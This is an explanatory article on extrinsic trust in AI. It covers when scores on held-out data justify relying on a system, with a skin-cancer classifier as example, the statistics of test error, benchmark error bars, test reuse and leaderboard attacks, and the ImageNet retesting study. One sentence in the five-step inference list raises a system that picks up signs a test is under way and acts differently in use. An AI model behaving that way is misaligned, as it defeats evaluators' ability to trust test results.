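# Extrinsic trust in AI: when evaluation on held-out data justifies relying on a system in new cases

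## What extrinsic trust is

Extrinsic trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system rests on the system's observed behaviour and on the evaluation in which it was observed, whereas intrinsic trust rests on an understanding of how the system reaches its outputs. Both terms come from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper that sought to define what people mean by trusting a machine-learning model. The distinction matters because nobody can explain many of the best-performing models, so a prospective user has little to judge them by except their past results.

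Suppose a company offers a skin clinic a classifier, a program that takes a photograph of a mole and answers "cancerous" or "benign". The company reports that the program correctly classified 94% of 2,000 photographs it had never processed before. The program is a deep neural network. To train it, a computer gradually adjusted millions of numbers inside it until its answers fitted a large set of examples. According to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), real classifiers of this sort match and often outperform doctors in tests, but it is virtually impossible to reconstruct how one arrived at a given answer.

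The clinic's next patient is not among the 2,000, and the clinic cannot check the program's answer on the spot. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a lung doctor who would not need to consult an X-ray classifier if he already had the true diagnosis. The clinic has to decide whether to rely on the program based on the 94% and whatever it can learn about how the company arrived at that figure.

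### Risk, contracts and warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues start from a definition of trust between people: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. Trust therefore requires risk, meaning that the user must believe an outcome they consider bad is possible but not certain. The clinic meets this condition because a wrong answer can mean a missed cancer or a needless operation. Someone who already knows the answer and runs the program out of curiosity does not trust it in this sense, even if they think highly of it.

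People often say they trust a model "to be correct", but the phrase is vague. Jacovi and colleagues take it to mean trusting that one can tell the cases the model gets right from the cases it gets wrong. They use a thought experiment to show this. Suppose a model sorts loan applicants into two classes and gets half of them right. It seems useless, since a coin toss would do as well. Someone then discovers that the model is right for 80% of one group of applicants and 20% of another group of equal size (the figures are only illustrative). Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can now use the model for the first group and ignore it for the second.

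They generalise this into the claim that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, meaning a specific behaviour that the user expects the system to maintain. The idea comes from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, who analysed trust between people as a belief that someone will stick to a commitment. A contract can concern accuracy, privacy, or equal treatment of different groups. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the whole set of contracts that a system has to meet its "trustworthiness profile". The clinic could have good grounds to trust its classifier on one of these contracts and none on another. Contracts also include their context, since a medical model may do well on cases like those it learned from and badly on cases with unusual features, even though the task is worded the same way for both.

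A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whereas trust is an attitude of the user, so either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification and whose patients very likely trusted her throughout. Prejudice can also lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it. Too much trust in a machine leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

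Users should therefore want their trust to depend on the system's real capability. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. More exactly, a user's trust in a model to keep a contract is warranted if altering the model's ability to keep that contract could, in theory, alter the user's trust. Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Large budgets tend to buy both good interfaces and good models, so the two go together. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. An excellent model will not let this user down today, but the habit of trusting attractive interfaces will serve the user badly with other programs. The harm done by that habit seems a better measure of what is wrong with unwarranted trust than the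 outcome of any single case.

### Two doctors

Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways, and Jacovi and colleagues illustrate each with a doctor. One doctor earns trust by citing respectable studies to support her claims. The other earns it through a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for its rigorous exams.

The doctor who cites studies illustrates intrinsic trust, which has two conditions. The user has to understand the system's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match the user's prior idea of good reasoning for the task. A model can be simple enough to meet the first condition and still fail the second. A small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson who does not know how to recognise skin cancer cannot tell whether its questions are the right ones. The user does not need to understand everything,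 however. Someone who is sure that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to the task can gain some trust just by learning that the model ignores commas.

Patients have extrinsic trust in the doctor with the long record because they infer her competence from its visible signs. An AI system's equivalent of that record is an evaluation, which is why Jacovi and colleagues write that "extrinsic trust is, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". Philosophers disagree about whether such a record is enough when no explanation is available. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that it can be. The clinic has to rely on such a record if it wants to use this classifier, so it needs to ask whether the test justifies trusting the classifier.

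### What the test has to be like

Training data are the examples from which the computer adjusts the model, in this case photographs of moles with their diagnoses. Held-out data are cases that the developer uses only to test the model, not to build or choose it. The developer tests on separate cases because a program that simply stored every training photograph with its diagnosis would score 100% on those photographs but couldn't diagnose a new patient's mole.

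A distribution describes which kinds of case occur and how often. Two clinics may see the same kinds of mole, but if one treats mostly elderly patients and the other mostly students, their distributions differ, and the same classifier can have different error rates at the two clinics.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, state precisely what a test on held-out images tries to estimate. Let the target population be all the N images that could ever come before the model, and let $p_i$ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly and 0 if it does not. The true accuracy is then the average over all of them:

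$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Nobody can compute this number directly. By a very conservative estimate, a camera could take at least $10^{400}$ different photographs at 1200 by 1200 pixels, so the developer has to test on a sample and estimate the number from the results. The cleanest way is to use a random sample, but random samples are rarer than one might think. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, but not of any other hospital's.

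For extrinsic trust, Jacovi and colleagues require both the model and the evaluation scheme to be trustworthy. They describe a trustworthy scheme both as one whose cases match the distribution of future cases and as one that only a capable system could pass, but these descriptions are not quite equivalent. The model can be trustworthy when the scheme is not, and vice versa. Suppose the clinic's classifier is excellent, but the company tested it on photographs that were also in the training data. A much worse program that had memorised those photographs would have scored at least as high, and the clinic would have trusted it at least as much. The clinic's trust is therefore unwarranted by the causal definition above, even though the classifier is good.

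Evidence for extrinsic trust can come from several places, and Jacovi and colleagues name three.

- Expert proxies. A specialist examines the system's behaviour or reasoning, and others rely on the specialist's opinion. The specialist need not trust the system herself, since she may have nothing at stake in its answers, and whether she deserves trust is a question about a person.
- Post-deployment data, meaning the cases that the system handles once it is in real use. No other cases are as realistic. But the true answers may be missing, so that the user has to fall back on some weaker signal of success, and nobody controls which cases arrive. A clinic that sees a certain rare cancer once in five years will learn very little about that cancer from its own records.
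- Test sets, meaning collections of cases for which somebody has already established the right answers. Their distribution usually differs from that of real use. In return, the tester can choose it, and can therefore aim at a particular contract, for instance by comparing the system's performance on two large groups of people of different races.

The company's 2,000 photographs are a test set. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions that a user makes when treating a test set or a deployment record as evidence.

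The data must accurately represent their source, with correct labels and a distribution that was representative for the contract at the time of collection. For example, Zanotti and colleagues report that some skin-cancer classifiers perform significantly worse on dark skin. This is a risk when photographs of dark skin are scarce in both the training and the test data. If the test data contain few such photographs, poor performance on them will barely lower the overall score.

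Shift over time must also be negligible. The photographs may have been representative two years ago, before the clinic bought a new camera or began taking referrals from another region.

The metric also has to represent the contract, so that a good result implies the capability and a bad result implies its absence. Accuracy can be a poor metric. If only 5 in every 100 moles in the test were cancerous, a program that always answered "benign" would score 95% and beat the company's classifier without finding any cancers. For some contracts, no metric is fully adequate. Jacovi and colleagues point out that fairness has several formal measures, each capturing a different aspect of the social demand, and that no system can satisfy them all at once.

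All three assumptions can hold partly, so it makes sense for the clinic to ask how far each one holds for these photographs and patients.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He imagines a thief who has watched a homeowner leave her house at nine every Monday and plans a burglary around it. The thief relies on her to leave, but it would be odd to say he trusts her the way a patient in chronic pain trusts the family doctor who has supported him for 15 years. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley surveys, the doctor has something that the homeowner's habits and AI systems both lack, such as goodwill towards the patient or an obligation to him. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, likewise attributes talk of trusting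 AI to people's tendency to treat machines as human.

Jacovi and colleagues accept that people merely rely on a stool to hold their weight, but reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so reliance is the wrong notion for what users feel. This answer seems weak because it shows only that users have the attitude, not that the attitude is appropriate towards AI, and they also grant that AI has no real intent. Al sets out to refute arguments of this kind in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) give a better reply in *Trust does not need to be human*, where they deny that trust has to be modelled on trust between humans. In his later work, Ferrario treats trust as a property that reliance has in varying degrees. Other things equal, the less a user monitors a system while relying on it, the more the user trusts it.

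The dispute is still open, but it matters little for the clinic. Hatherley grants that AI systems can be reliable, and a test score is evidence of reliability. If he is right, "extrinsic trust" is a misleading name for well-founded reliance, but the questions about the 94% are the same.

### From the score to the next patient

The clinic did not run the test, so it starts by trusting someone else's report of the result. It needs five inferences to get from that report to relying on the system for a new patient.

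1. The program was right on 94% of the held-out photographs, so it would be right on about 94% of the population they came from. This needs a fair draw, enough photographs, and no leakage of the test cases into the training of the model or the choice between candidate models.
2. So it will be right on about 94% of this clinic's patients. This needs the clinic's future cases to resemble that population.
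3. So it will keep the contract that the clinic cares about, which is presumably to catch cancers without causing a great many needless operations. This needs the score to measure that.
4. So it will do in use what it is capable of doing in a test. For a mole classifier this is hardly in doubt, but it matters for any system that can pick up signs that a test is under way.
5. So the clinic may act on its answer for this patient. This needs the average to be informative about the single case, and a 94% average is compatible with 99% accuracy on seven moles in eight and 60% on the rest.

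If the clinic were 90% confident of each of the five inferences, given the ones before it, it could be only about 59% confident that the whole argument holds. It can improve on that figure by examining the weakest inference more closely, or by recording how the program performs on the clinic's own patients. Whether its doctors would then adjust their trust to match the records is a separate question.

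## How a held-out score supports an expectation about new cases

The clinic's first inference runs from the 2,000 test photographs to the population they came from. It links two numbers, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the empirical error and the expected error. Suppose a test set $D_e$ contains cases $x_i$ (here photographs) with correct answers $y_i$ (diagnoses). The model $f$ gives the answer $f(x_i)$, and a scoring rule $\ell$ turns each answer into a loss, here 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The empirical error is the average loss on the test set:

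$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The company's program made 120 mistakes on 2,000 photographs, so its empirical error is 0.06. The expected error is the average loss over the whole population:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $(X, Y)$ is a case drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The company can calculate $\hat{R}$, but the clinic wants to know $R$.

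Estimating R from cases the developer kept aside is called the holdout method. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a major early funder of AI, helped make it standard. Researchers had promised the agency working translation and object recognition within months or years but had not delivered, and its staff struggled to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted a scheme of concrete tasks, public data for building programs, and scores on data the builders had not seen. This let it compare programs without judging the ideas behind them.

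### Why training scores are too high

If 1,000 programs each guess at random whether the same 100 moles are cancerous, a typical program will get about 50 right, but the luckiest will get about 66 right. A developer who picks that program and advertises 66% accuracy has reported the result truthfully, but the program will be right only half the time on new moles.

Training is a much larger search of the same kind. The computer searches many possible settings for those that best fit the training photographs, and part of the fit is luck. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, call this "double dipping", because the developer uses the same data to choose the program and to estimate its accuracy. In an extreme case, a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the training sample closely but fail on new data, because there was no pattern to learn.

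The luck of the search can't inflate the score on a photograph that played no part in it. The program is already fixed when the company draws the photograph, so the average loss over all the photographs it might have drawn is R, by definition. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for n test photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(f)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)] = R(f)$$

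Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions of the test. The calculation fails for training photographs because $f$ depends on $(X_i, Y_i)$.

Developers also need to compare candidate models during development. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report for the US Department of Defense, describes the common practice of setting aside 10–20% of the training data for this purpose, as "validation data". A separate evaluator then tests the finished model. Photographs in the test set can't be used for training, so the model has fewer to learn from.

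### How far apart the two errors can be

Knowing that a score is unbiased is of little use on its own, because the score can still be far off. A test on a single photograph is unbiased, but its result is always 0% or 100%. The clinic needs to know how far off the company's figure is likely to be, and it can bound the likely error using an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

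Let $Z_i$ be the loss on the i-th test case. Each $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and has average R, and the cases are independent. The empirical error exceeds R by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $\sum(Z_i - R) \ge n\varepsilon$, or equivalently, for any positive number s, when $\exp(s\sum(Z_i - R)) \ge \exp(sn\varepsilon)$. The chance that a positive quantity reaches some threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold. Hence:

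$$P(\hat{R}-R \ge \varepsilon) \le \exp(-sn\varepsilon)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(s\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Z_i-R)\Big)\Big]$$

Because the cases are independent, the average on the right splits into a product of n averages, one for each case. Hoeffding showed that each of them is at most $\exp(s^2/8)$ for any quantity confined between 0 and 1. The whole right-hand side is therefore at most $\exp(-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8)$. This is smallest when $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. The same argument covers an empirical error that is too low, and adding the two chances gives the guarantee:

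$$P(|\hat{R}-R| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 92% of 1,000 held-out cases right. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality, $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{(\ln 40)/2000}$, or about 0.043. So before the test, there was at least a 95% chance that the score would land within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy.

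Most testers instead rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The curve's width depends on the standard error, here $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08/1000}$, or about 0.0086. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.7 points. Hoeffding's margin is wider mainly because it has to hold even for a program that is right half the time, when results vary most. The bell-curve method gives 3.1 points for that program. Hoeffding's margin also holds for any number of cases, whereas the bell curve is an approximation that can be inaccurate in small tests.

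The clinic's score of 94% on 2,000 photographs has a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points using Hoeffding's inequality, or 1.0 point using the bell-curve approximation. Halving either margin takes four times as many photographs.

The mathematical case for extrinsic trust is that the derivation does not depend on how the program works. It holds for a small decision tree, a network with a billion parameters, or a hidden person giving the answers.

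### After the draw

Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. Once the company has its 2,000 photographs, they are either representative or not. If they happened to be unusually easy, the program's true accuracy might be 89%, and the company couldn't tell from the results. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that at least 95% of the intervals testers construct this way contain the true value.

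People often read a 95% confidence interval as a 95% chance that the true accuracy lies inside that particular interval. That reading requires a prior, which is a view of how likely each level of accuracy was before the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 920 right answers out of 1,000, this prior gives a 95% probability that the accuracy lies between roughly 90% and 93.5%, almost the same range as the bell curve gives. But a clinic that knows of ten similar programs, all with accuracies near 80%, should not start from a flat prior and should expect somewhat less than 92%.

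### Three conditions and how far they can be relaxed

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are sufficient for inferring the expected error from the empirical error.

1. The test data are independent of the model. In particular, the developer has not used them for training.
2. The test cases are i.i.d., that is, independent draws from one distribution.
3. There are enough cases for the empirical error to be a reasonable approximation of the expected error.

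In the derivation above, we can treat $f$ as fixed because the model is independent of the held-out data. Because the cases are i.i.d., every loss has the same average $R$, and the expectation of the product splits into a product of expectations. The number of cases determines the margin.

None of the three is strictly necessary. Some dependence between the model and the test data, such as when developers reuse a test set, is tolerable if the tester accepts wider margins. The number of cases needed depends on the decision. If the clinic only wants to know whether a program that scored 94% is really better than 80%, a hundred cases are enough even by Hoeffding's bound. When data arrive in sequence and one case can influence the next, it can be enough that the overall statistical pattern stays the same over time.

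The i.i.d. condition is the hardest to take literally. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of sampling voters, where an i.i.d. sample would require someone to repeatedly pick a voter at random from the entire population. It adds that even defining a good population is often tricky.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, go further and deny that a true distribution exists when the predictions are about people. They imagine three loan applicants who share a rare combination of favourable attributes, two of whom default. It would be odd to say that the true probability of default for such people is two thirds, since that figure could change a great deal with one more applicant and depends on whether the population covers ten years or twenty.

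We can replace the distribution with an urn that contains a finite number of actual cases, and then count the possible draws. Suppose an urn holds ten moles, of which the program misclassifies two, and the tester draws five. There are 252 possible draws. In 140 of them the tester finds one mistake, which matches the true error rate of 20%. In 56 the tester finds no mistakes, and in another 56 the tester finds both. As the urn and the sample grow, draws with an error rate far from the true one become a tiny share of the total. Hoeffding's bound also holds for draws without replacement, so the clinic loses no precision by treating its test this way.

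Höltgen and Williamson note, however, that a share of possible draws is a probability only if every draw is equally likely, which is an additional assumption. The clinic could make this true for its stored photographs by selecting among them at random. But it cannot include next year's patients in a selection made today, so it has to assume that past cases resemble a random draw from past and future cases together, which raises the philosophical problem of induction.

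Choosing test cases in a biased way produces an error that does not shrink as the test set grows. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if an image's chance of entering the test set has a correlation of 0.1 with the model's getting it right, a sample of half of all the images in the population is no more accurate than a random sample of 100. They also cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of ten. The correlation cannot be calculated from the sample, so the clinic has to ask the company how it chose its photographs.

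### Why the training score cannot do the job

If test data are so valuable, the company might prefer to train on all its photographs and correct the training score for luck. Statistical learning theory, which Soviet mathematicians began to develop in the 1960s, provides such corrections. If a developer chooses among k programs that were fixed in advance, the chance that any of them has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ away from its expected error is at most $2k\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$, which is k times Hoeffding's bound, so choosing among a few programs weakens the guarantee only slightly.

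A neural network has no short list of candidates, so the theory replaces k with a measure of capacity, meaning roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit whatever data it meets. One such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible combination. Höltgen and Williamson derive a bound of this type for their urn. Take a training set of $l$ cases and a class of VC dimension h, with at least as many cases left in the urn as in the training set. Then the share of draws in which some model's training error differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from its error on the remaining cases is less than:

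$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,\exp(-\varepsilon^2 l/4)$$

With a million training cases and a margin of 5 points, this bound is tiny for a VC dimension of 50 but far above 1 for a VC dimension of 60. A share can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of adjustable weights, which can run to billions.

A network can do well on new cases even when its capacity bound is empty. Networks trained on real photographs often do well on new ones, and Grote and colleagues describe the mismatch between this success and the classical theory as one of the deepest theoretical problems in machine learning. A capacity bound has to cover every model that training might have produced, including one that has memorised noise. A test on held-out data avoids this problem because only one model remains when the test begins, so k is in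 effect 1 and Hoeffding's bound applies however large the network is.

### Error bars for language models

Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, are mostly tested on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks. Developers tend to report the percentage of right answers and highlight the best score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) recommends treating the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite supply of similar questions and reporting a standard error beside each score.

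Many benchmarks break the independence assumption by design. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, about what 1,000 independent questions would give.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than either score alone. Models tend to find the same questions hard. If both have answered the same questions, the tester should subtract their scores question by question, which cancels much of the shared difficulty. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If the variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller reports a reduction of only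 a third for this example, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula and inputs give 1/12.

The slip also affects Miller's best-known figure, the number of questions a benchmark needs to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. He arrives at 969, but the corrected number is about 727. Both figures apply only if the tester can read off each model's probability of answering correctly. If the tester has only one right-or-wrong answer from each model per question, Miller's illustrative assumptions imply about 3,600 questions. If each model answers every question ten times, they imply about 1,000. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions therefore still holds after the correction, though many tests need more.

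Many newer benchmarks are far smaller, since questions that challenge the best models are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues mention one with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 mathematics problems. They simulated tens of thousands of tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with a known true accuracy, and checked how often the bell-curve interval contained it. Intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often with fewer. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though it were certain that the model never errs.

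They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that gives a range of about 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies in the main simulations came from the same flat prior that the method assumes. The Wilson interval also did well without that advantage. In further simulations with other priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on the bell curve. For small tests with clustered questions, even Miller's corrected standard error gave intervals that were too narrow.

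In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that testers report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope.

NIST's *New Report*, a companion publication from February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The usual margin of error is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and the only uncertainty is in how the model's answers vary between attempts. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark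 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This produced narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data, some of which the tester can check. The technique also reveals differences that don't show up in an average. For example, a set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their results on the table problems varied less across repeated attempts at the same question and more from one question to another.

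Someone who plans to use a model on new questions needs to know its generalized accuracy, but the margin of error for that figure assumes that the benchmark's questions were drawn at random from Miller's imaginary supply. In practice, benchmark writers write or collect their questions, often considering what is hard for current models. The reported margin is therefore best read as a minimum, because it covers the chance variation in a random draw but not the effect of the writers' choices.

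## Test data that is reused or leaks into training

If 100 models guess at random on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the best of them will score about 54%, even though none trained on those cases. Picking the model with the highest score inflates a held-out score just as it inflates a training score.

Held-out data can influence a model in two ways. In adaptive reuse, the developer never trains on the test cases but chooses or changes models based on earlier scores on them. In contamination, test cases or close copies of them end up in the training data. Either way, the model is no longer independent of the test data, so the usual margins of error no longer apply. The skin clinic cannot tell from the 94% whether the company tested one program or five hundred on its 2,000 photographs.

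### How fast the error grows

If the company lists k models before it looks at any test score, the bound for programs fixed in advance, $2k\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$, covers their scores. On 1,000 cases, the 95% margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 9.4 points for a million. The margin grows slowly with k, roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so reuse would rarely matter if developers listed their models first.

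Developers don't usually work this way. They test a model, look at the score, and build the next model accordingly. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the danger with an attack on machine-learning competitions. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts such competitions, participants receive the test cases without the answers. A submission is just a list of guesses, and Kaggle returns its score. Someone who knows nothing about the task can climb the leaderboard as follows:

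1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers and note the scores.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each case, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

With 4,000 hidden answers, the lists that survive step 2 are right on about 50.6% of the cases on average. That edge is tiny, but it adds up when hundreds of lists vote. A short calculation gives the approximate scores to expect, when the true accuracy is 50% throughout:

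| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 71% |

Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can do this much damage. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final submission scored well on those 4,000 but remained at chance on the other 8,000.

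The usual guarantee fails because it treats the model as fixed, whereas the developer's next model depends on the test data through the earlier scores. We can still get a guarantee by counting every model the developer could have produced. If each score leads to one of two next models, there are fewer than $2^k$ possible models over k rounds. Replacing k with $2^k$ in the bound makes the margin grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, where n is the number of test cases. For 100 rounds on 1,000 cases, the margin is 19 points, compared with 6.4 for 100 models chosen in advance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the adaptive guarantee as exponentially worse in k, and notes that it guarantees nothing once the number of models tested reaches the number of test cases.

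### Giving away less information

The counting argument also suggests a remedy, which is to reveal less with each score. Blum and Hardt's own proposal, the Ladder, works like this for a chosen step size $\eta$:

1. Compute the error of each new submission on the hidden answers.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
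3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

An error rate can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times before it reaches zero, so the leaderboard can reveal new information only about that many times, however many submissions the developer makes. A larger step makes the published score coarser, but a smaller one lets out more information. Ignoring logarithms, coarseness adds about $\eta$ to the score's error and the released information adds about $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$. The two are equal when $\eta = n^{-1/3}$, which leads to Blum and Hardt's guarantee that, with high probability, the published best score is off by at most a constant times $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

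For 4,000 cases, $n^{-1/3}$ is about 6 points, which is useless in a contest where the leaders are half a point apart. Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version without a fixed step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences from the previous best submission. They call its significance test primarily heuristic, but this version held up well against their attack. It also produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality.

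The Ladder is weaker if one participant holds many accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) bounds the number of test cases needed, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

A developer often wants to know more than whether a model is the best so far, for example whether a particular feature of the data predicts the answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout for such questions. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out data. The developer can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm does the following:

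1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, it returns the training average, which the developer could have computed anyway.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

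The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that changing any single held-out case barely changes the probability of any answer. A developer who receives only these answers can't tailor a model to the particular cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that with n held-out cases, the developer can ask a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the number of questions that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n².

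A simulation tested Thresholdout on pure noise. Each of 20,000 cases had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and half the cases served as the holdout. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate, with reported accuracies that could be off by up to about 4 percentage points. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

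With the constants in the published theorem, however, the guarantee requires about 17 million held-out cases to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant to be applied directly, and they used looser settings in their simulations.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets for almost a decade, with none of these protections. If the worst-case theory described normal practice, much of the apparent progress should not have been real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for two benchmarks. Models sort photographs into 1,000 categories in ImageNet and much smaller pictures into ten categories in CIFAR-10.

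For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, gave crowd workers much the same instructions, and selected 10,000 images. Every model they tried did worse on these, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error into three parts:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{old}}-\hat{R}_{\text{new}} = (\hat{R}_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})+(R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}})+(R_{\text{new}}-\hat{R}_{\text{new}})$$

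As before, $\hat{R}$ is the empirical error and R the expected error. The first part includes any effect of reuse, the middle part comes from the difference between the old and new distributions, and the last part is sampling error on the new set. With 10,000 images, that sampling error is about one point, which is far too small to explain the total difference.

One model's drop in accuracy can't show which of these two causes was responsible, but a comparison of many models can. If reuse were responsible, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the longest history of tuning against the old test. Instead, on ImageNet, AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, while the best model fell by 10.7. Each extra point a model scored on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.7. The models' rankings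 hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues then showed how much the scores depended on the way they collected the data. Crowd workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the category in question. From the same pool of candidates, the researchers built three test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the images. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when the average selection rate was 73%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%. Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contained correctly labelled images from the same website.

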